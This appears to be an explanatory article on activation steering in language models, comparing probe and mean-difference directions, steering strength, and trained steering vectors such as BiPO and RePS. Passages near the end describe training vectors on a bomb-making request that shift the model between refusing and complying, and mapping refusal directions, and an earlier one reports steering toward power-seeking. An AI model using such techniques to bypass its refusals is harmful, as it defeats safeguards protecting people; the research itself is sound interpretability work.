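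They attribute this to the criterion covering only negative examples. In the two-number example, adding Δμ moves the negative average to (2, 1), where positive examples lie. It also moves the positive average to (4, 2), where neither class is centred and the criterion does not imply a good result. A researcher could avoid some of this harm by steering only when a detector finds the behaviour absent. The probe's shorter length may also have limited the harm, since a smaller push overshoots less.

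### How far to move

The damage to positive examples raises the question of how strongly one can apply the mean difference. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse this mathematically in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* for h → h + αv, where v is the mean difference and α is the steering strength. Their simplified model has one free vector per context and a single matrix that turns that vector into token scores. They assume that the model has learned the training data perfectly, that each concept is a fixed set of tokens, and that every context contains only one concept.

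Each token z then has a log-odds M(z), which measures how much more probable the token is after positive contexts than after negative ones. Under these assumptions, steering multiplies the token's probability by e^(αM(z)) and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the possible next tokens are "wonderful", "good" and "terrible", with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% and log-odds of 2, 1 and −1. At α = 1, "good" rises to 46%. It falls to 29% at α = 2 and to 13% at α = 3, because "wonderful" has risen to 87%. The two positive words together rise from 40% to 88%, then 99%, then almost 100%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their model, the total probability of the target concept always rises with α, roughly along an S-curve, while most single tokens rise to a peak and then decline, until only the tokens with the highest log-odds remain.

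The position of the peak depends on the context. A token gains probability as long as its log-odds are above the current average over all tokens. This average starts higher in a context that already expresses the concept, so the peak should tend to come earlier there. That may partly explain why the mean difference did so much harm on Im and Li's positive examples, where they measured the probability of one particular answer letter. However, the theory doesn't directly cover such letters, because they don't form a concept of their own.

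Taimeskhanov and colleagues also calculate the cost. For small α, the model's prediction error on its training text rises by

½ · V · α²,

where V is the average variance of the log-odds among the tokens that the model might produce next. There is no term in α alone because training has already minimised the error, so a small step in either direction can only increase it. Doubling the strength therefore costs about four times as much. For very large α, the normalisation steps of a real transformer leave only the steering vector's direction, and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

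They tested the predictions on eleven language models with 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. The error curves were U-shaped around zero and flattened at high strengths, and most tokens' probabilities rose and fell as predicted. The probability that the generated text contained the concept, as judged by another language model, mostly followed an S-curve. In the exceptions, punctuation sometimes became the most probable next token and the text degenerated. To choose α, they recommend first ruling out strengths at which the output collapses, then looking for the strongest effect with the prediction error below a chosen limit.

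A fixed limit on disturbance also makes comparisons between directions fair, because the same limit applies to every vector, whatever its original length.

### From the best detector to the best steering vector

The most thorough comparison of this kind, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, November 2026), tested directions along the whole path between a probe and the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker calculated (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ for 13 values of λ and scaled each result to length 1. The values ranged from one thousandth to one thousand times τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. The mean difference itself was the fourteenth direction. Measuring λ in units of τ makes the models comparable, because τ is about 0.01 in Llama and at least 4,000 in Gemma.

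There were fewer examples than dimensions, so as λ approaches zero, the formula keeps only the part of Δμ that lies outside all the variation seen within the classes. The result is not the true Fisher discriminant. Training examples of the same class do not vary along this direction, but new examples may. Some regularisation is therefore useful even when detection is the only aim.

Sadeghi and Becker studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used true and false answers from TruthfulQA for truthfulness, and 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews for sentiment. They calculated the directions on one half of the data and tested them on the other, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model.

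For detection, they measured the AUROC of w·h at the last token. For steering, they changed the activation to h + a‖h‖w, where a sets the strength relative to the activation's length ‖h‖. They measured the effect on truthfulness as the change in the log-probability of the true answer compared with the best false one. For sentiment, they cut off each review after 24 words, added "Overall, the experience was", and measured the shift from eight negative words to eight positive ones.

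The side effect of a direction was the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. For each model and concept, the budget was the side effect that the mean difference produced at a fixed small strength. Every direction's steering effect was then interpolated to that budget, so that no direction could score higher merely by disturbing the model more.

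In all six combinations of model and concept, the best detector was at or near λ = τ, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best directions for steering were much closer to the mean difference. Each range in the table contains all directions within one standard error of the best. The last two columns give the effect of an intermediate direction relative to that of the mean difference. The intermediate direction was chosen on one part of the test data and its effect was measured on the other.

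| Concept and model | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to Δμ | Intermediate direction, original texts | Intermediate direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
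| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The separation between detection and steering held up well. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test for both concepts at ten layers in each model, giving 60 combinations. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were, although the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference hardly steered. When they reread the results at budgets from a quarter to four times the original, the best steering direction was still at 3τ or above in all six main combinations.

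It is much less certain whether an intermediate direction beats the mean difference. In the original test, the gain for sentiment was 27–56%, but the researchers had calculated the directions from up to 120 words of each review and steered on a short, cut-off version. When they used the same short texts for both, the gain vanished in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The large gain for truthfulness in Gemma with matched texts is also misleading. It arose mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of the mean difference to about a third of its previous size.

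The gain also varied with the layer and the steering operation. For truthfulness, it was clear at some layers and absent at others. Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating the activation towards w instead of adding w to it. In the four combinations where rotation could reach the same side effect, the best direction for detection again differed from the best direction for steering. With rotation, intermediate directions steered truthfulness more strongly than the mean difference did, by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen. But the strength of this method varies with the text, and in these two models it applied the intermediate directions more strongly to the test questions than to the neutral sentences, which biased the comparison in their favour.

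A simple calculation supports the filter-and-pattern explanation. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the part of a push that lies along Δμ changes the behaviour. The direction at λ = τ had a cosine similarity of only 0.25–0.46 with Δμ, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as along Δμ, so it should steer more weakly. In most cases it did. Across all 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 or higher in each of the six combinations. The predictions were consistently too low for Gemma, whose mean difference contains a large component that contributes to neither detection nor steering. A moderate λ can reduce such a component, which may explain why intermediate directions sometimes do better.

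The study used small pushes, and its budget covers only the next token of neutral sentences, so the directions may still differ in how much they disturb a long answer. The steering effect is a shift in probabilities, which may not change the model's answer. The detectors came from a formula, so trained probes could behave somewhat differently. Even so, the results are a good reason to test a probe before reusing it for steering. The same recorded activations provide both Δμ and Σ, so a researcher can calculate separate directions for detection and steering with little extra work.

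The two kinds of direction also differ in how well they transfer to another model. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the three models' activation spaces. A transferred detector kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own detector. A transferred mean difference kept 44–93% of the steering effect of the target model's own, a smaller share than the detector kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds they had fixed in advance. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts worse than neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the maps.

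The two uses were less clearly separate for a third concept. Using 4,000 factual questions, Sadeghi and Becker calculated a direction for "unknown" from those that a model failed to answer correctly in six attempts. They then steered with it to make the model say "I don't know" more often. Among wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again, the mean difference raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The direction chosen for detection raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it was clearly worse only in Llama. The separation found for truthfulness and sentiment may therefore be absent or differ in size for a new concept.

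## Training a vector to change the model's output

The calculations in the previous section use only activations and labels, not the text the model then writes. This is one reason a good detector can steer badly. In output optimisation, the researcher chooses how to score the model's output and trains a vector until the score is high.

### The training loop

The researcher chooses a layer, freezes all of the model's weights and creates a vector v, which starts at zero or at small random values. A training program then repeats four steps:

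1. Run a text through the model, adding v to the activations at the chosen layer.
2. Calculate a loss from the output. The better the output scores on the concept, the lower the loss.
3. Work backwards from the loss through the later layers to find how a small change to each number in v would change the loss. These sensitivities form the gradient.
4. Move v a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

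Fine-tuning uses the same steps to change the model's weights. When training a vector, the gradient still passes through the later layers, but only v changes.

Suppose that, in the two-number example from the previous section, the later layers turn an activation into the output score 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂. The gradient of this score is (0.8, 0.6) for every activation, so v grows in that direction from the first step of the loop. Adding a vector of length 1 in this direction raises the score by 1.00, compared with 0.98 for the mean difference and 0.89 for the Fisher direction.

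The optimised vector is the best only under the limit on length. If all three steps are equally large relative to the noise, the gain is 1.39 for the optimised vector and 1.56 for the mean difference. Without a limit, the example has no best vector, because doubling v doubles the gain.

Real models are not linear. The gradient differs between texts and changes as v grows, which is why the loop takes many small steps.

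### Scores and penalties

The simplest score is the log-probability of a reference answer, which can be one word or several paragraphs. The program feeds the model the reference answer and records the probability of each token given the tokens before it, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

A preference score compares two answers, one with the concept and one without. Training adjusts the vector v to raise the log-probability of the answer with the concept relative to the other. Any effect that raises both log-probabilities by the same amount cancels, much as shared content cancels in a contrast pair.

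The score can also be a verdict on text that the model has written itself. Wehner and colleagues describe a method that asks a language model whether an output fits the concept and uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the score. The difficulty is that the model picks its tokens at random, and a gradient can't pass backwards through a random choice. Reinforcement learning avoids this by making good outputs more probable after the fact. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained vectors this way to improve answers to mathematics problems. They moved v in the direction

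average of (r − b) · ∇ log p(y | x, v),

where y is an answer the model wrote to prompt x, r is its reward and b is the average reward of all answers to the same prompt. Suppose that the model writes 16 answers, 4 of them correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Then b is 0.25. Each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 and becomes more probable, while each wrong one gets −0.25 and becomes less so.

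A program can check a mathematical result, but for most concepts a judge has to assess the output, and judges make mistakes. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered a small Gemma model towards "evil", the judge, a larger Gemma model, counted outputs with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Such mistakes inflate the score in an evaluation, and in training they would train the vector to produce "cold" and "sad".

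Regularisation adds a second term to the loss that penalises unwanted changes. Examples from Wehner and colleagues include a penalty that keeps the edit sparse and, to limit side effects, one on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and unsteered token probabilities. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) derives the ideal distribution for such a trade-off between reward and deviation from the original model, in which each response's original probability would be multiplied by an exponential function of its reward. In general, steering cannot produce exactly this distribution, even with a separate vector for every token position, so training looks for a good compromise among the distributions that steering can produce.

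### One vector for one sentence

The method began with Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022). In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, they tested whether adding the right vector to a frozen GPT-2's activations would make it write a given sentence word for word. They trained a separate vector for each of 256 sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia, to maximise the sentence's log-probability.

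Adding a vector at layer 6 of the 12-layer model made it reproduce the sentences with a BLEU score of 100, which means a complete match. Adding the vector only at the first token still gave 99.8. The score fell to 34 when the vector was added at the embedding layer. It was 7 when the vector was added just before the final conversion to token scores, probably because too little of the model remained to turn one fixed vector into a sequence of different words.

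A vector like this is of little use on other text. If the sentence is "The soup was wonderful", making either "soup" or "wonderful" more probable lowers the loss. One example isn't enough to determine which of its properties is the concept, and the vector's 768 numbers are more than enough to encode the whole sentence.

Averaging vectors over many sentences separates a concept from the sentences' other content. Subramani and colleagues trained a vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, then subtracted the negative average from the positive one. Topics such as soup appear in both sets, so they largely cancel. To change the sentiment of a new sentence, they trained a vector for it and added or subtracted a multiple of this difference. At a strength of 2, "the taste is excellent!" became "the taste is unpleasant." At 1.5, the model got stuck repeating "bitter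 taste". *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), which looks back on this work, gives the steering vector as λ(z₊ − z₋), the scaled difference between the two averages. This is again a mean difference, but between optimised vectors instead of recorded activations.

Later methods mostly train one shared vector on many examples. Each step uses the average gradient over a batch, so changes that help most of the answers accumulate, while changes that help only one tend to cancel. Shared training also takes less compute, since it needs one run instead of hundreds. It also directly optimises the vector that the researcher will use, whereas the average of several good vectors may not be a good vector.

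### The language-modelling loss

With a shared vector, the log-probability score becomes the ordinary language-modelling loss,

L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, v),

summed over the tokens of each reference answer and averaged over the examples. A typical training example comes from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. The question asks what a fixed asset in finance is, the concept is biochemical compounds, and the reference answer, written by GPT-4o-mini, likens the asset to a protein.

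This loss has no negative examples, so it rewards every property that the reference answers share, including both the biochemistry and GPT-4o-mini's flowery style. It also doesn't train the vector to suppress the concept, so subtracting v may not remove the concept.

### BiPO: two answers and two directions

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, addressed both problems with bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO). They started from a weakness in contrastive activation addition (CAA), which records activations at an answer letter. In one CAA question, someone finds buried gold and asks whether to keep it secretly. Cao and colleagues appended the letter for "keep it" and added the CAA vector for wealth-seeking, but the model still went on to advise against keeping the gold, so the activation at that letter was evidently a poor record of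 wealth-seeking behaviour.

BiPO therefore uses complete answers. Each example has a question q, an answer r₊ that shows the behaviour and an answer r₋ that shows the opposite. Write G(r) for the change in an answer's log-probability caused by steering:

G(r) = log p(r | q, dv) − log p(r | q).

The loss is

L = −log σ( dβ [G(r₊) − G(r₋)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At each training step, the program sets d at random to 1 or −1. When d is 1, it adds v, and the loss falls if r₊ gains on r₋. When d is −1, it subtracts v, and the loss falls if r₋ gains on r₊. The same vector thus learns to promote the behaviour in one direction and its opposite in the other.

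The loss adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for fine-tuning on preferences, and measures every gain against the unsteered model. The constant β limits how far training moves away from that model. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss starts at 0.69 because v is zero and so both gains are zero. If adding v raises the log-probability of r₊ by 2 and lowers that of r₋ by 3, the difference is 5 and the loss falls to 0.47. When the difference reaches 30, the pair's influence on v is only about a tenth of what it was at the start, so training does little to widen the difference further.

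GPT-4 rated Llama-2-7b-chat's open-ended answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed a behaviour. For power-seeking, the average was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. For wealth-seeking, the averages were 1.46, 1.89 and 1.25. Adding both vectors together raised the averages to 2.67 for power-seeking and 2.30 for wealth-seeking. BiPO gave a wider range of control than CAA on all four personas tested. It also improved the model's truthfulness on TruthfulQA, while CAA barely changed it. Accuracy on general knowledge questions was 45.9% without steering and stayed between 45.4% and 46.0% with four persona vectors.

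### RePS: no anchor to the original model

Measuring gains against the original model suits moderate changes of attitude but may suit more unusual requests less well. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out that an unsteered model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. They suspected that a loss tied to the original model limits the vector's effect in such cases, and proposed Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS) as an alternative.

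For an answer y₊ with the concept and an ordinary answer y₋, RePS calculates

Δ⁺ = β⁺ · (log p(y₊ | x, v) / |y₊|) − log p(y₋ | x, v) / |y₋|,

where |y| is the number of tokens. Dividing by the length prevents long answers from losing merely because they contain more tokens. The weight is

β⁺ = max( log p(y₋ | x) − log p(y₊ | x), 1 ),

so the more improbable the original model finds the steered answer, the more that answer counts. The original model still sets this weight, but the loss no longer compares the steered probabilities with the original ones.

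Suppose both answers have 20 tokens, and the original model gives the steered answer, with the concept, a log-probability of −50 and the ordinary answer −30. β⁺ is then 20, and Δ⁺ starts at 20 × (−2.5) + 1.5 = −48.5. When Δ⁺ is this negative, −log σ(Δ⁺) is almost equal to −Δ⁺. Raising the steered answer's log-probability by 0.1 per token therefore reduces the loss by 2, while lowering the ordinary answer's by the same amount reduces it by only 0.1. For unlikely concepts, this half of RePS is close to a language-modelling loss with a small penalty on the ordinary answer's log-probability. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the two losses produce vectors with high cosine similarity.

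The other half trains for suppression. BiPO subtracts the vector from every activation, whether or not the concept is there. During this part of RePS training, the program instead removes the component along v where it is positive:

h → h − (max(h·v, 0) / ‖v‖²) v.

With v = (0.8, 0.6), the activation (2, 1) has a component of 2.2 along v, and removing this component leaves (0.24, −0.32). The activation (−1, 0) has a negative component along v, so it stays the same. RePS then computes a second loss, which is lower when the ordinary answer is more probable than the one with the concept. It adds this loss to the first.

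### The experiments on Gemma

Wu and colleagues tested the losses on Gemma models from 2 to 27 billion parameters, with 500 concepts per layer for the smaller models and 100 for the larger. They trained each vector on 72 pairs of answers. They then steered the models' answers to new instructions, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a vector that gets 0 on any one of them gets 0 overall. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength for each concept and the other half to measure the score.

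| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 | – | – |
| BiPO | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 | – | – |
| Language-modelling loss | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| RePS | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |

RePS beat the language-modelling loss in every comparison, but by only 0.01 and 0.04 on the two largest models. The researchers used a single random seed, and the best scores varied by up to 0.05 in a smaller check on repeated runs. Asking the model to include the concept worked better than any vector, except at layer 10 of the smallest model. Scores for the 12B and 27B models are not comparable with the others, because these models could write much longer answers.

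The gap between BiPO and RePS is large, but the loss may not be the only cause. For RePS and the language-modelling loss, the researchers multiplied v by a random strength at each training step, between 2 and 20 for the smaller models. They trained BiPO only at a strength of 1. The strength matters because activations are long vectors, and adding a short v hardly changes them. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) report that vectors trained with the language-modelling loss at a fixed strength of 1 scored only 0.07 on the 2B model and 0.02 on the 9B. BiPO might also have done better with random strengths.

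*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) also used BiPO, on larger models. It trained vectors for relationship-seeking behaviour in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and found that middle layers worked best. The two results don't conflict, because acting friendlier is much closer to what a chat model already does than bringing biochemistry into a finance answer.

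To test suppression, Wu and colleagues used prompts that ask for the concept and steered with negative strengths. They reversed the concept rating, so that leaving the concept out scored higher. RePS scored 1.04 on the 12B model and 1.03 on the 27B, compared with 0.91 and 0.94 for the language-modelling loss. On the smaller models, RePS scored slightly lower than the language-modelling loss, although only RePS included training for suppression. Instructing the model to avoid the concept scored highest on every model, between 1.26 and 1.45.

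The researchers also used both kinds of optimised vector as detectors. Vectors trained with the language-modelling loss recognised the concept in texts better than RePS vectors did, even though RePS vectors were better at steering.

### Training the strength and steering fewer tokens

Choosing the strength after training takes hundreds of sampled answers per vector, so Bao and colleagues train the strength α together with v. The two depend on each other because only their product αv affects the model. If both change fast, the product grows out of control, and if both change slowly, training stalls. The researchers derive from a theoretical analysis of very wide networks that the step size for α should grow with the square root of the number of entries in the activation, and the step size for v should shrink at the same rate. The constants still need tuning, but only once for each model and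 layer.

Bao and colleagues' second change is to add the vector only at the first two and last two tokens of the prompt (four at each end in some experiments). Most methods add it at every token of the prompt and the answer. With their change, the vector affects the answer only because later tokens collect information from these positions through attention. The table compares both kinds of vector, trained with the preference loss that RePS builds on. The lower half gives the model's accuracy on primary-school arithmetic while it is steered towards unrelated concepts.

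| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering score, every token | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Steering score, a few prompt tokens | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| Steering score, prompting | 0.70 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Arithmetic, unsteered | 79% | 93% | 97% |
| Arithmetic, every token | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| Arithmetic, a few prompt tokens | 50% | 67% | 79% |
| Arithmetic, prompting | 61% | 89% | 93% |

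Vectors that act on every token almost destroyed the ability to do arithmetic. Cao and colleagues reported unchanged knowledge scores, but their vectors pushed the model towards modest changes in attitude, and their test only required choosing between given answers. A constant push has many more chances to cause an error in a long calculation.

On the arithmetic prompts, which were about 1,000 tokens long, the two Gemma models expressed the concept less successfully with steering at a few prompt tokens than with steering at every token. Only the larger Qwen model did better.

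### Where steering becomes fine-tuning

Training a vector on reference answers is close to doing a small fine-tune. Wehner and colleagues note that adding a vector to a feed-forward layer's output is equivalent to adding it to that layer's bias, a set of constants among the model's weights. So one could store the steered model as an ordinary model with slightly different weights.

Low-rank representation fine-tuning (LoReFT) goes a step further by making the change depend on the activation. As Wu and colleagues write it, with h as a row of numbers,

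h → h + (hW₁ + b − hW₂)W₂ᵀ.

The columns of W₂ are a few directions at right angles to each other, and hW₂ gives the activation's coordinates along them. LoReFT replaces these coordinates with new ones, hW₁ + b, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if the only direction is (0.8, 0.6), with W₁ = 0 and b = 2, the new coordinate is always 2. The activation (1, −2) has a coordinate of −0.4, so LoReFT adds 2.4 times the direction and gets (2.92, −0.56). An activation whose coordinate is already 2 stays the same, whereas a steering vector would push it further.

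Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard fine-tuning method, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Its effect also depends on the input, and researchers can merge the product into the weights permanently. The training loop and possible losses are the same for a vector, LoReFT and LoRA, but the results differ in how directly they represent a concept. Researchers can reverse a vector, scale it or compare its direction with another vector's. A LoReFT edit can use several directions and treat each activation differently, so there is no single direction to compare.

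In the RePS experiments, more flexible methods did not reliably steer better than a plain vector. When trained with RePS, LoRA and LoReFT matched or beat the vector on the 2B model. On the 27B model, the vector scored 1.27, LoRA 0.98 and LoReFT 0.44, even though the vector acted on one layer and the other two methods each acted on four. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search for training settings might have helped LoRA and LoReFT.

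### How much can a fixed vector learn from rewards?

Improving a model's mathematics is a harder test for a vector than inserting a topic, because the right change seems to depend on the problem. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) took models that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics, science, programming or following instructions. They froze the original model, added one trainable vector to each selected layer, and trained these vectors to make it imitate the improved version. On most tasks, the vectors recovered more than 85% of the improvement. In image generation, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on vectors alone produced larger gains than training the full model.

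When the model to imitate was less similar to the original, full fine-tuning did best, LoRA came second and the vectors came last, with their performance collapsing in some cases. Vectors also did badly near the output, which Cai and colleagues traced to the vectors' fixed strength. At four late layers, they kept a single direction but let its strength vary with the activation at each token, and performance improved at all four. A version with as many trainable numbers but constant strength didn't bring the same improvement. This suggests that a vector of constant strength can work at earlier layers because the many layers after them adapt its effect to the context.

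A vector can raise accuracy a lot without representing anything like "reasoning". Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding correct answers. On six mathematics benchmarks, it closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training. The vector mainly made "To" more probable as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

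## Different optimised vectors with the same effect

A vector can produce a behaviour without being the one the model normally uses for it. One example was the mathematics vector that worked mainly by starting the answer with "To". Wehner and colleagues list the ability to verify a representation by steering as an advantage of representation engineering, but successful steering is weak evidence for an optimised vector, because training selects it for its effect on the output.

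### Hundreds of vectors for writing code

In the summer of 2024, a participant in MATS, a research training programme, found about 800 vectors that each made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in code, although they were all orthogonal to one another. The search started from a vector that made the model respond with Python code when added at layer 8. The researcher recorded the average layer-16 activation that this vector produced on a request for bomb-making instructions, then used gradient descent to train a second vector to produce the same average. After each training step, the program removed the second vector's component along the first. Each later vector was kept orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

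An activation in this model has 2,048 numbers, so at most 2,048 vectors can be orthogonal to each other. The search produced 1,558 before the vectors began to shrink to zero. Most vectors up to the 800s made the model turn the request into a program, usually in Python and sometimes in JavaScript. Most of the later ones made it either refuse or comply in plain text. Roughly the first 700 gave almost the same next-token probabilities on that request as the original vector. The vectors that produced code also worked on other kinds of prompts.

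The original vector's length was fixed in advance at 7, while the new vectors were about 20 long. When the researcher shortened some of the new ones to 7, the model refused as it normally would.

### Can one direction explain them all?

Suppose that only the component of the added vector v along one unit direction g matters, and that the model writes code when g·v reaches a threshold c. The shortest vector that works is then cg, with length c. Now take m orthogonal vectors and scale them to length 1, giving u₁ to uₘ. The products g·uᵢ are the coordinates of g along m perpendicular axes, so by Pythagoras' theorem

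(g·u₁)² + … + (g·uₘ)² ≤ ‖g‖² = 1.

Each product is the cosine between g and one of the vectors. If 800 vectors share the total equally, each squared cosine is 1/800, so each cosine is about 0.035. Each vector then reaches the threshold at a length of c/0.035, about 28 times the minimum.

Finding 800 orthogonal vectors with the same effect does not imply 800 representations, because vectors that are long enough could all work through one direction. If the original vector's length of 7 were the shortest that works along that direction, a vector of length 20 would need a cosine of at least 0.35 with it, and no more than 8 orthogonal vectors can have that. For all 800 vectors of length 20 to work this way, the shortest length that works must be about 0.7 or lower, which would make the original vector ten times longer than necessary. That is possible, since nothing in the search kept it short.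 Adding a vector of length 0.7 along the gradient of a score for code would test this.

The averages are harder to explain. If only g·v mattered, the average of 20 working vectors should work too, because its score is the average of theirs. But the model refused when the average of the first 20 was used. An average of 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 is about 4.5 long. When the researcher scaled such averages back up to the length of the individual vectors, the model produced code again. This fits an effect that depends on how far the activation moves within a large subspace, not on its component along one line. The layers between 8 and 16 are non-linear and can turn many different pushes into similar activations at layer 16, which is what the training rewarded. The experiment is evidence against a single linear direction for code, but it doesn't show that the model has hundreds of representations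 of code.

Refusal provides better evidence for several directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) used gradient descent to look for a cone of refusal directions, in which every combination of the basis vectors with non-negative weights must also strengthen refusal. It found cones with up to five orthogonal dimensions in all the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The number of dimensions alone does not establish whether the model uses several directions, because five orthogonal vectors could each have a cosine of 0.45 with one shared direction. Each would then need to be only 2.2 times as long as a vector along the shared direction to have the same effect, and all their non-negative combinations would also push the model along that direction.

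### Edits at random places

The same problem applies to the location of an intervention. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argued that a successful edit does not show that its location was necessary for the behaviour, or the best one to edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They first used inference-time intervention, which trains a probe on each head, keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a mean difference at each. On TruthfulQA, intervening on these heads worked clearly better than intervening on random sets of 16, which often had no noticeable effect.

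Optimising the edits at the 16 probed heads with a preference loss made the answers about as truthful and informative as fine-tuning across all heads did. Optimised edits at the same random heads as before often did just as well. Editing a single head was enough for 5 of 24 heads chosen at random, and none of those 5 had an accurate probe.

These edits added a direction only at the chosen heads, though its strength could depend on the output of every head in the layer. All heads also add their output to the same residual stream, so it is not very surprising that edits at many different heads can be useful. But the result undermines the first comparison, in which the probed heads had looked special. That comparison had mostly measured how well the mean difference worked at each head. The probed heads kept only a slight advantage, on multiple-choice questions.

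### Directions that switch on an inactive pathway

An optimised direction can even work through a part of the model that normally contributes nothing, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated. They used activation patching, which runs the model on one text but copies in an activation h′ from another. To patch along a unit direction v, one copies only the component along v:

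h → h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

The smallest example is a network with three hidden units. It turns a number x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0. The third varies with the input and affects the output. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71, 0) changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The second unit becomes nonzero because the first unit differs between the two inputs and the patch spreads that difference across both units. The output becomes 5, the same as if one had copied the third unit.

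The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John were at the shop, and John gave a drink to", and a patch should change the answer from "Mary" to "John". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. In the hidden activation of one feed-forward layer, patching along the trained direction removed 46.7% of the correct name's lead in logits, whereas copying the entire hidden activation increased the lead by 8%. At least three quarters of the dimensions of this activation do not affect the layer's output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell to 13.5%. A direction trained in the residual stream kept most of its effect in a similar test, falling from 140.7% to 127.5%.

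In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, object that this test would reject even the third unit of the small network, because only 20% of its effect survives the removal. But that figure assumes the remaining vector is left at its shortened length. Scaled back to length 1, it has the full effect, and so does the remainder of the diagonal. Only one hidden direction influences this network's output, so the test can't distinguish the third unit from the diagonal.

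The criticism of the language-model experiments by Wu, Geiger and colleagues is stronger. The direction in the feed-forward layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, so removing almost half of the lead is a large effect for one component. In a factual-recall experiment, Makelov and colleagues had also trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reasonably ask for training on many examples and testing on unseen ones. They also reject the word "illusion" because they think such directions reflect how the network arranges its activations.

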